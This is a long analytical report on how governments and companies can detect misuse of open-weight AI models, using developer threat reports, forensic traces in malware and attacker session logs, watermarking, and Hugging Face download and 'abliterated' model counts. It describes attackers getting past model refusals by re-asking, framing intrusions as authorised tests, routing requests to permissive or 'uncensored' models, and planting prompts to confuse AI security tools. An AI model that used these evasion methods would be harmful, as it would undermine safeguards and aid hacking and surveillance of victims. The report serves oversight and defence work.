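Published results aren't always detailed enough to check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Developers would state what each test measured, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. SecureBio has published its own rules for independent assessments, which build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

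In April 2026, SecureBio had eight days to assess two early versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The models scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge, but the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. Evaluators mainly need funding to run the same tests on a published open-weight model. A foreign developer that has already released its weights has little reason to pay for this, so government contracts are the more dependable way to get open models tested regularly.

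## Developers' threat reports

Companies that run models on their own servers can sometimes see who is misusing them, and some publish part of what they find. The fullest of these threat reports come from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose main products are closed-weight models. The reports are still useful for monitoring open-weight models, because they show what people try to do with AI. Occasionally, someone caught misusing a closed model is also running an open one.

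### From detection to publication

Anthropic's web page *Threat Intelligence* sets out six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Much of the detection is automatic. Classifiers, programs trained to recognise particular kinds of request, check traffic and can block it. In May 2026 a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and the investigation that followed uncovered a platform that was secretly supplying Claude to dozens of life scientists.

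Other leads come from outside the company. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about a user who had returned after a ban led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya.

Investigators then read the account's activity, look for related accounts and try to work out who is behind them. Identifying the user often depends on the user being careless. Staff at Iranian propaganda institutions hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their employers while talking to Claude. Anthropic attaches a confidence level to many of its attributions. It had only low confidence that a man recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than one of its officers.

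The company bans the accounts, adjusts its classifiers and decides whom to tell. Banned users often come back. The operator of the life scientists' platform returned within days under new identities.

Finally, the company chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found, so they are a poor basis for estimating what most misuse looks like. Routine payroll fraud, for example, is unlikely to appear even if it is common.

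### Anthropic's September 2026 report

The report covers accounts that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of Claude's abilities by other AI companies.

In one of the state cases, a Russian-speaking group that Anthropic links to the espionage group Midnight Blizzard targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents watched for signs that security software had detected the group's malware, then rewrote and retested it until nothing detected it. The human hackers stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. An antivirus company would have seen a stream of new malware files but would have struggled to tell that an AI model was producing them.

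A criminal case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. Another stole login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The hackers also stole their victims' keys to AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Activity on a stolen key appears under the victim's name, so even a developer with complete logs can at first suspect the victim.

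The five biological cases were harder to interpret.

| Research | Claude's part | What the biology classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that could make chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Asked to help write a grant application, later edited research papers | Blocked the application but not the later editing |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
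| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Didn't block it |
| A catalogue of venom toxins, with software to design new ones | Helped to build both | Largely let it through |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | Helped with the research and with progress reports | Largely let it through |

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. The same experiments can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and the toxin projects had stated medical aims. The company was suspicious because the chikungunya work was to take place at a military institute, and because the scientist redesigning toxins told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. All five scientists also reached Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, often through disguised accounts. But a scientist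 in such a place has to get around the restriction even to study something harmless, so this is weaker evidence of a bad purpose than it looks.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Threat reports seldom include this kind of context for their alarming cases.

The biological cases also suggest that better access to prompts would not always reveal a user's purpose. Anthropic had thousands of messages from the bird flu researcher and still couldn't establish what the work was for. A government that recovered the same conversations from a self-hosted model would face the same problem, and might do better only if it also had intelligence about the institution.

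### Why the account totals differ

Anthropic has published two much larger counts. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

Anthropic banned the 1.45 million accounts for breaking any of its terms, including the rule about which countries may use Claude, so they could include a student in an unsupported country who wanted help with an essay. Users lodged 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans in the same six months, equal to about 3 per cent of the appeals. Most banned users never appealed, so that percentage is weak evidence of how many of the other bans were mistaken.

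The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic banned for hacking. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques hackers use. This selection probably leaves out people whom Anthropic stopped after a request or two. They found that 560 of the users had sought help with developing malware, while only 54 had used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

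The study also gave each account a risk score, and the share rated medium or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They calculated the risk score by adding together scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. If they had multiplied these, someone who built working malware but hadn't attacked anyone could have scored zero for impact and therefore zero overall. Adding them is more useful for deciding whom to investigate, but it also means that risk scores can rise without a rise in successful attacks.

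Dividing 832 by 1.45 million (0.06 per cent) doesn't give the share of banned users who were hackers, because the two figures cover different periods and the smaller one leaves out hackers whose activity Guru and colleagues couldn't classify.

The number of accounts in a threat report can also differ from the number of people using them. Anthropic found one man in Bangladesh producing fake news through 29 accounts. In contrast, the single account used for the smallpox-related grant application served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. To turn these counts into a rate of misuse, a government would need to know how many users or requests the company had checked and how much misuse its checks had missed.

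### OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

OpenAI publishes both collections of cases and reports on single operations. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers romance scams, fake law firms and several covert influence campaigns. In August, OpenAI reported on a group of scammers in the Cambodian town of Poipet, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The same month, it banned Russian accounts that had promoted a fake index of countries' "sovereignty", according to Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026).

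Much of the evidence in these cases is what wrongdoers say about themselves. In one romance scam, the scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either claim. Wrongdoers also lie to their employers about what they have achieved. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* covers an OpenAI report from October 2026 on a campaign in Latin America. The people running the campaign had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even ones they had nothing to do with. An investigator who believed their internal reports would have overestimated the campaign's effect.

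Evidence from outside the service can correct for this. When a Chinese user described a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, OpenAI's investigators searched for its hashtags and found the posts. None of the YouTube videos they found had more than four views. OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (material confined to one community on one platform) to 6. OpenAI gave the Latin American campaign a 5, its highest rating so far, because politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly as a result. The scale makes the two companies' influence cases roughly comparable, but it measures reach, so it doesn't help in assessing hacking or biology cases.

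Microsoft can see some attacks from the victims' side because so many organisations use its software. In July 2026, its researchers described a method of spreading malware through hotel Wi-Fi, which they called CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic later recognised the same method in its logs of the Russian espionage group. The two accounts are stronger together because Microsoft's covers the method of attack and Anthropic's shows how the hackers used AI. In 2026, Google published a tracker on attempts to copy models' abilities, a type of misuse that Anthropic and OpenAI have also reported.

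### What the reports contain about open-weight models

Developers' threat reports contain very little about open-weight models. OpenAI's clearest example is the Chinese user in the Takaichi case, whom the company linked to law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics, which involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user's reports mentioned that the teams behind the operations ran AI models locally, including the open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen.

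In mid-October 2025, the same user asked ChatGPT to plan the campaign against Takaichi, and it refused. Two weeks later the user returned with a status report showing that the campaign had gone ahead, apparently without ChatGPT. OpenAI did not establish whether an open-weight model had planned it instead. The teams may have used DeepSeek or Qwen, or people may have written the plan themselves.

Self-hosted language models come up in three of Anthropic's cases:

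- A consultant in Mali used Claude to write the software for a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system writes its intelligence files with a language model on the operator's own computers. Banning the consultant ended Claude's part in the design work, but the system kept running.
- A Chinese military researcher built software for choosing which radars and air defences to jam or attack, including targets in Taiwan. He ran a self-hosted model on an internal network alongside Claude and connected the software to it.
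- A group of Russian freelancers tried to put a small language model aboard attack drones, where it would help decide whether to attack, observe or return to base.

Anthropic doesn't name the self-hosted model in any of these cases, so the cases can't show which open-weight models people misuse. They suggest that people use a strong closed model to design a system and a local model that no developer controls to run it. Three cases are too few to show how common this is.

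All of these cases were discovered because the people involved also used Claude or ChatGPT. Suppose one in ten people who misuse an open model also use Claude for the same project, Anthropic catches a fifth of them, and half of those it catches mention the open model. Anthropic would learn of one case in a hundred, and it might not publish all of those.

Mentions of other models are more common, but often too vague to help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the company was increasingly finding people who seemed to use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described Chinese users who had also used a model from another American laboratory. Anthropic reported that a Chinese company running fake dating apps used Claude for conversations and another developer's small model to suggest replies for its human workers, but did not say whether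 the small model was open-weight.

The life scientists' platform is the closest example of what people do when a closed model stops helping them. Its operator wrote software that sent biology requests to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them, and ran a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic described one of these models as a competitor's but did not say whether its weights were public. None of these cases clearly shows someone moving to an open-weight model because of a ban.

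### Copying abilities by distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often do this with their own models. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, using fake accounts and stolen keys. The seven include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, all of which publish open-weight models. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, and more than 23 million to Moonshot.

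Distillation can copy a skill from a closed model into an open-weight model, which anyone can download without the closed model's safeguards. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distillation helped a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers contained little on those subjects. If that is right, a closed-model developer can't prevent the transfer of these abilities by blocking only dangerous questions.

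Anthropic competes with all seven companies, and the counts of exchanges come from its own logs. Outsiders can't easily check who was behind the accounts or how much the copying improved any model. A large number of exchanges shows that a company tried hard to copy Claude, but not that anyone was harmed.

Still, these logs could give governments an early warning. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers prepared for the release of GLM-5.3 by building hacking puzzles from public lists of software flaws and collecting an American model's solutions. They used a different American model, Claude Opus 4.6, mainly to grade the answers. They had first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, but gave up because its safeguards against hacking got in the way. Z.ai's own explanation of the model's improvement is compatible with this account. A government that learned of the puzzles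 at the time would have known to prepare a hacking test before the weights came out.

### Misuse of open-weight developers' own services

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral all sell access to models on servers they run, so they can collect the same kind of logs as Anthropic. A government could ask each company how many accounts it bans, why, and whether it reports any of them to the authorities. The answers would cover only the hosted copies, but people who misuse those copies may be more like the people who download the weights than Claude's users are.

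Meta's reports on covert campaigns are a different kind of source because they cover activity on its social networks, where a company can see a fake account's posts but usually not which model wrote them. In 2023, for example, Meta linked a Chinese influence campaign known as Spamouflage to people associated with law enforcement.

Some evidence about users of Kimi and DeepSeek comes from a competitor, Anthropic. It alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work and kept some of the exchanges for training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

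Anthropic could therefore read requests from people who thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance camera data about one person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Engineers working on a case system for a Chinese police force built a tool to compare people's movements with police records. These examples show that state security bodies use the hosted services, but they aren't a representative sample. DeepSeek, for instance, selected users of certain programming tools, so requests typed into its ordinary chat page may never have reached Claude.

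If the allegation is right, an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's service may receive some answers from a different model. Anthropic doesn't suggest that this happened when UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service, but the possibility is a good reason to repeat such tests on the published weights.

### What closed-model misuse can predict

Threat reports are most useful for showing intent and technique. A government can choose tasks for its tests of open models from a list of what people asked Claude to do. Several hackers in Anthropic's report also relied on PentAGI, a free program that directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in, or similar tools. Anyone can download these tools, and Anthropic can't ban anyone from using them.

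The techniques could spread to open models fairly quickly. Apart from one distillation case, the people in Anthropic's report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos. By July 2026, CAISI had judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. An open model could therefore probably have assisted with some of the hacking that Anthropic describes by the time the company published its report. There is less evidence that one could have assisted in the biological cases, one of which involved the newer Claude Opus 5.

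People stole API keys, bought access from resellers and opened accounts under false names to use Claude when they could have downloaded an open model. This suggests that, for their purposes, a closed model was worth the extra effort and the risk of being caught. It is weak evidence about criminals in general, because those who were satisfied with an open model had no reason to use Claude.

Anthropic's interests also shape what it publishes. A threat report makes its developer look vigilant, and Anthropic's conclusions favour identity checks and access programmes for trusted users, which a company can apply to a hosted model but not to downloaded weights. These interests don't make the cases false, and Anthropic also disclosed failures, such as a Chinese police academy student who got past a refusal by asking again and obtained advice on controlling ten named citizens. But a government should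 be more cautious about the company's choice of cases and general conclusions than about details that others can check, such as a web address or a published post.

Developers' threat reports are harder to compare because they have no common format. Anthropic numbers its groups, OpenAI gives operations names such as "Date Bait", and Anthropic devised the risk score used by Guru and colleagues. CNA reported that OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts were involved in its October 2026 cases. It would help to have a short standard form, which could cover the type of harm, the number of accounts, how the company found them, any confirmed victims, and whether the user mentioned another model and where that model was running. Recording the last item would take investigators little time and would provide evidence about open-weight models that is currently collected only by chance.

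### Sharing unpublished findings

Companies share some information with governments and one another without publishing it. After investigating the life scientists' platform, Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities and the other affected AI laboratories. It also gave Apple and Google details about the fake dating apps that it had left out of its published report. OpenAI shared both of its October 2026 cases with the relevant authorities, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

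The details a developer leaves out of a threat report can be more useful to governments than the report itself. In the biological cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, the institutions and most of the biological agents, partly to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong. An intelligence agency that knew an institute's name could check it against export records and what it already knew about weapons programmes. Without the name, a government can do little more than note that such research exists.

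Much of this sharing is at the company's discretion. Anthropic describes passing on intelligence "where appropriate" and generally doesn't say which governments received it. A small country can't tell from the report whether anyone would warn it about an attack on its ministries. Some reporting is more regular. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic sent 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material. Police and governments can also make legal requests for account data.

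The company may have nothing to hand over, though. The life scientists' platform hid its users' questions by routing them through a service that didn't store conversations. Sharing also works only if another company can act on the warning. Anthropic could alert the other laboratories whose models the platform was using, but no developer could act if the operator moved those requests to an open-weight model on its own hardware.

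## Traces of models in malware and intrusions

When an attacker runs a model privately, no developer has logs to search, but the attack can still leave evidence on the victim's computers or the attacker's own. The table lists the main kinds of this evidence, starting with those that identify a model most conclusively.

| Evidence | What it can identify | If the attacker self-hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
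| Model files on a seized server | The exact model, often including modifications | Found only in this case |
| Session logs saved by the attacker's software | The model named in the log, and what the attacker asked it to do | May still exist |
| Prompts, model names or access keys inside malware | The model that the malware requests | Prompts and names may remain, but no provider's key |
| Network calls to an AI service | The company, but seldom the model | Calls go to a private server, or there are none |
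| The style of code or commands | That someone probably used a model | The same |

Investigators can recognise an unmodified model file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the hash matches that of a published file, they know which model was on the disk, though not whether anyone used it in the attack. A model's name in a log or a piece of malware is weaker evidence because whoever runs a server can give a model any name.

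### Malware that calls a model

In 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware it called LAMEHUG. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) attributes it to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. LAMEHUG was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation.

LAMEHUG posed as a program for generating images. In the background, it used Hugging Face's API to send requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. One requested Windows commands to collect details of the computer and its network, and another requested commands to copy the user's documents into a folder. The malware ran whatever commands the model returned and sent the results to the attackers.

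The code contained the model's full name, which leaves little doubt about which model the attackers meant to use. Google thinks they were probably using stolen access tokens, which Hugging Face could in principle trace to their owners.

If APT28 had run Qwen on its own server, the LAMEHUG malware would still have contained the prompts, but investigators would have had no access token to trace and no provider to ask. The model would have been conspicuous on a victim's computer, since its 32 billion parameters take up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or 16 gigabytes at four bits. The attackers could also have asked Qwen for the commands in advance and pasted them into the malware, which might have left no sign of a model. LAMEHUG is firm evidence of misuse but weak evidence of marginal risk, because a competent programmer could have written the same commands.

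PromptLock came closer to full self-hosting. The security company ESET found this ransomware in August 2025 and determined from its code that it used OpenAI's gpt-oss, running on a local server. The model wrote scripts that could search a computer's files, copy them out and encrypt them. PromptLock turned out to be an academic prototype from New York University, and Google lists it as a proof of concept. The program contained its prompts and the model's name even though the model was self-hosted, but these weren't enough to identify the program's author or purpose. A government that counted PromptLock as a crime committed with gpt-oss would have been wrong.

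Google's 2025 list of malware with AI features has five entries, and only LAMEHUG and PromptLock call a named open-weight model. Investigators could easily misread the prompts embedded in the other three. FRUITSHELL contains prompts meant to confuse AI security tools. These prompts aren't evidence that the attacker used a model. QUIETVAULT uses whatever AI tools the victim has already installed to search for passwords and keys. PROMPTFLUX calls Google's closed-weight Gemini, but requests the "latest" release of one version, so the same code could call a different model a few months later.

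### Google's zero-day case

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes criminals who planned to use one against many targets at once. Their Python script bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular tool for managing computer systems if the attacker already had a valid password. Google found the script and alerted the tool's maker. This may have prevented the attack.

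Google had high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model to help find the flaw and turn it into an attack. It did not believe the model was Gemini, and it named no other. Its evidence was the script, which had a textbook layout, detailed help menus, a great many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. The flaw, an exception the tool's programmers had written that contradicted their own login rule, was also of a kind that language models are good at spotting and conventional scanners tend to miss.

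This evidence shows more clearly that a model wrote the script than that a model found the flaw. A person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the attack, and the script might look the same.

Style is even less useful for telling open models from closed ones. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking open and closed models are equally likely, and that certain stylistic features appear in 80 per cent of attack scripts written by closed models and 70 per cent of those written by open ones. Finding these features would raise the probability of a closed model only from 50 to 53 per cent. Because all of this evidence is in the script, it would be the same whether the model was self-hosted or hosted by a provider.

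Governments could narrow the possibilities by asking every large developer to search its logs for fragments of the script. If a developer found a match, that would be strong evidence that its model was used. If no developer found one, an open-weight model would be somewhat more likely, but a developer might also have deleted the conversation or never stored it.

The commands an attacker sends can also show that a model was used. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, analysed a break-in on 10 May 2026 recorded by the security company Sysdig. The intruder copied an internal database in under two minutes, and Clark concluded that an AI agent was choosing the commands as it went. The intruder had guessed at the database's contents, asking for one table that didn't exist in the software the other tables resembled. It also put separators between results, which help a program read them but are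 of little use to a person typing commands.

One command included a note in Chinese that meant "See what else we can do". Models from many countries can write Chinese, so the note doesn't show that the model came from China. Clark did not name the model, because it was running somewhere Sysdig couldn't see.

### Attackers' recovered session logs

Investigators can use session logs to answer many questions that they can't answer from style alone. In June 2026, OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* described files from a hacked server that an attacker was using to reach other targets. Before cleaning the server, its owner copied the attacker's working directory, which contained logs of more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models recorded in the logs were Claude Opus 4.5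 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both closed-weight. The logs also contained the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' reasoning.

The files documented break-ins at 14 or more companies. The models seldom objected because the attacker described the work as an authorised security test. Nine policy violations were recorded for Claude and one for Codex. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) notes that nothing in the logs confirmed that he had made any money. He had asked Claude to edit his CV, which gave investigators his full name. They believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

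Investigators can misattribute activity even with logs this detailed. The attacker had stolen the Claude installation from a software developer, so the directory also held months of the developer's innocent work. OALABS separated the two users by sorting the sessions by date.

The same attack with a self-hosted model could have left very similar files, because the agent software writes them on the machine where it runs. The agent's name doesn't prove which model it used. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes someone who connected Codex to a server unconnected to OpenAI. With a self-hosted model, investigators would have no developer's records to check the files against.

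OALABS thought someone could probably repeat the attacks with a less restrictive model such as Kimi. Uren (2026), in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, went further, writing that the hacker could "easily" get the same automation from a locally hosted Qwen 3.6. Both opinions are informed, but neither source reports a test on the same targets.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, draws on a larger collection of session files. One Spanish-speaking attacker looked for flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When a model refused to help, the attacker switched to an "uncensored" one, which did the work. In at least one case the agent copied an app's database containing records on more than 1,300 users.

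This is better evidence than anything in the developers' threat reports that refusals can push attackers to another model. But Talos doesn't name the uncensored model or establish that the attacker was hosting it. Sellers use "uncensored" for both modified open-weight models and hosted services whose underlying model the buyer can't see.

Finding an AI agent on an attacker's server doesn't prove that the agent contributed to the crime. Talos recovered conversations from a Turkish-speaking attacker who had taken over other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. He used AI for general work on his servers, but nothing in the conversations directly connected the AI to the mining software.

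### Open models in the 2026 cases

The clearest identification of open-weight models in 2026 comes from an attack tool with no known victim. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes how someone in India found a poorly secured model server on 12 June and connected a hacking tool to it. Sysdig could observe the server, and the tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig captured the stages of its attack plan, from identifying software to stealing passwords.

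The tool requested at least seven models by name. Four were open-weight, including small versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.5 and an "abliterated" copy of Llama 3.3. The other three were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the server couldn't have been running. The list therefore shows which models the tool was set up to request, but not which model generated the responses.

All the targets were on private practice networks. Clark acknowledged that the tool might have a legitimate purpose, although using someone else's server without permission is illegal. Sysdig would not have seen any of this activity if the developer had run the same models on their own hardware.

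Zenity Labs used honeypots, decoy servers that attract attackers, and caught someone directing an attack agent at a real French auction site. The decoy captured the agent's instructions, including the target, and blocked the attempt. The instructions didn't establish which model the attacker would otherwise have used.

DeepSeek also turned up in a campaign in which a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reported that the attacker had used AI-assisted scripts but didn't name the AI services. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Russian-speaking threat actor uses AI toolkits to breach 600+ Fortinet firewalls*, independent researchers linked the tools to Claude and DeepSeek. The attacker had left attack plans and source code on a poorly secured server.

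CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* describes both as commercial models that the attacker's software contacted during break-ins. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but this attacker apparently paid for a hosted service or used someone else's account, so the company running the service may have had records. None of these 2026 investigations confirmed that an attacker had used a self-hosted open-weight model to break into a real victim's network.

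### Fingerprints and watermarks

Researchers are developing methods to identify a model when its name does not appear in any log or label. These methods require either the model's output or the model itself, and investigators usually have only the output.

In one common design for an output watermark, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the software makes the model more likely to choose from one half. Someone with the key can count how many tokens came from the favoured half, which should be about 50 per cent in ordinary text. Chance would produce 130 or more favoured tokens out of 200 less than once in 50,000 times, but it would produce 13 or more out of 20, the same 65 per cent, about 13 per cent of the time. The commands that LAMEHUG requested were short, and a working command leaves little freedom in the choice of words, so a watermark would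 be hard to detect in them.

Developers can instead build a watermark into the weights. Some methods add a faint pattern to the weights' values, which investigators can look for if they have the model file. Others train the model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt, which investigators could send to the model on an attacker's server if it was still running.

Casper and colleagues report that common modifications, such as fine-tuning, merging models, deleting some of the weights and storing the weights less precisely, can make output watermarks undetectable. Many people do these things for ordinary reasons, so a watermark can disappear without anyone trying to remove it. Some patterns in the weights are harder to remove, but distillation can still defeat them.

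Investigators can also try to identify which model another was derived from, even without a watermark. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a modified model still resembles its parent, and statistical tests can show whether two models were trained independently. Police could compare one seized model file with a few dozen popular models using fairly little computing power, but mapping every model on Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons. Existing methods also work less well when a model was merged from several parents or when someone has deliberately hidden its origin.

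Casper and colleagues checked the published documentation for 16 prominent open-weight models or model families and found no mention of provenance measures for safety, though some developers may use them without saying so. Matching text to an open-weight model would also be less useful than matching it to a closed one, whose developer can search for the account that produced the text. If investigators matched a script to Qwen, anyone who had downloaded Qwen could have produced it.

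### Why forensic cases can't give rates

Strong forensic evidence can prove that an attacker used a particular model and show what the model contributed. Session logs are the best evidence of this kind, especially when they match damage on the victim's systems. But forensic evidence reaches the public only if someone notices the attack, recovers the right files and decides to publish them, and each of these steps is more likely for some attacks than for others.

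Talos found its files because attackers had exposed them by mistake, so careful attackers are underrepresented. Investigators can't correct for this by assuming that skilled attacks come from skilled groups, because Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that most of the models involved were closed. Attackers may prefer closed models, but Talos describes collecting logs left by tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and a search for those tools' files will mostly find closed models.

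A government could do better by examining every intrusion in a defined group, such as all those that a national response team handled in a year, and recording the cases where it couldn't identify a model. Suppose it examined 200 intrusions and found signs of AI in 30. If it traced six to closed models and two to open ones, 22 would remain unidentified. Open models could account for anywhere from 7 per cent of the 30 cases (if all 22 involved closed models) to 80 per cent (if all 22 involved open ones). Some of the other 170 attackers may also have used a model without leaving any sign, for example to write commands in advance.

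## Hosting platforms and scans of exposed servers

Anyone who self-hosts a model first has to get a copy, usually from a hosting platform, which may have a record of the download. Hugging Face is the main platform for language models, and Civitai specialises in image models. Internet scans by security companies also provide some evidence of what happens after the download, because they find model servers that their owners have left open to strangers.

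### What a platform records

| Record | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|
| Model files, upload dates and the uploader's account name | Anyone |
| Descriptions, tags and the parent model the uploader names | Anyone |
| Download totals | Anyone, for most models |
| Account holders' contact and payment details | The platform, or a government with a legal request |
| Network addresses of people who download | The same, for as long as the platform keeps them |
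| Prompts sent to models that the platform itself runs | The same, if the platform stores them |

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a page that holds its files, a description and some tags. Researchers can collect these details from thousands of repositories automatically. Many descriptions name the model that the uploader started from and the data used to change it, so researchers can trace which models were derived from which. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B. Its description listed a training dataset of harmful material, though it didn't state whether the model had safeguards. When Lin and colleagues tested the model, it answered about 93 per cent of harmful requests.

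Uploaders write these descriptions themselves, so the trees have gaps. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs couldn't establish where the parent model came from for 777 of the 12,360 repositories it studied.

Hugging Face evidently handles network addresses too. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, the site counts all the files of a dataset that one address downloads within five minutes as a single download. The public can't see the addresses. A government that obtained them might trace them to a VPN company, a university or a rented server.

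An account name would be more useful, but many downloads don't require one. Some developers require a login to download their models, but Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) points out that copies uploaded by other people often have no such requirement, so someone can download a copy without leaving a name.

Hugging Face gives even paying customers limited details about downloads. Its usage page for organisations shows how much data each member has downloaded, but Hugging Face states that it doesn't record which models or files they downloaded, so an employer couldn't use the page to find out whether a member of staff had downloaded an uncensored model. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a service that shows organisations the total downloads for each model they publish.

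Prompts reach Hugging Face only when it runs the model on its own service, as it did for the LAMEHUG malware.

### What a download count means

A large model often comes in dozens of files, so counting every file download would exaggerate its popularity. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site instead counts requests for particular "query files", such as a settings file that most software fetches along with the weights. This works well for ordinary use, but it can overcount or undercount downloads.

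According to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, a model's count can stay at zero while people use it if the repository has no recognised settings file or if their software fetches only the weights. The site can also overcount downloads of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, because it counts each GGUF file. A person who copies a whole repository containing 12 compressed versions could add 12 to the count. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user who recorded the figures daily reported that some all-time counts had gone down.

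Even a perfect count of downloads wouldn't show how many people use a model. If a company tests its software on ten temporary cloud servers every night, and each server downloads the model afresh, that one company accounts for 300 downloads in a 30-day month. An inference provider might download the same model once and serve 10,000 people with it. Someone else might give copies to five friends on a memory stick, and the platform would have no record of them.

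Sokhansanj found 43.1 million recorded downloads of 8,608 repositories he identified as containing safety-modified language models, with figures missing for 837 of them. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads on its own. Download counts give a reasonable idea of relative scale, but they are evidence of little beyond that.

### Counting modified models

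Three research projects have tried to count the modified language models on Hugging Face, and two news organisations have reported simpler counts of models labelled "abliterated". NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported more than 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News reported that a search for the word returned more than 8,000 results by October 2026.

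| Source | Count | Date or period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 models | To March 2025 | Links to known uncensored models and datasets |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 repositories | To September 2025 | Keywords in names, tags and descriptions |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 repositories | January 2024 to March 2026 | Keywords and known accounts, sorted by GPT-5 |
| NPR | More than 6,000 models | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated |
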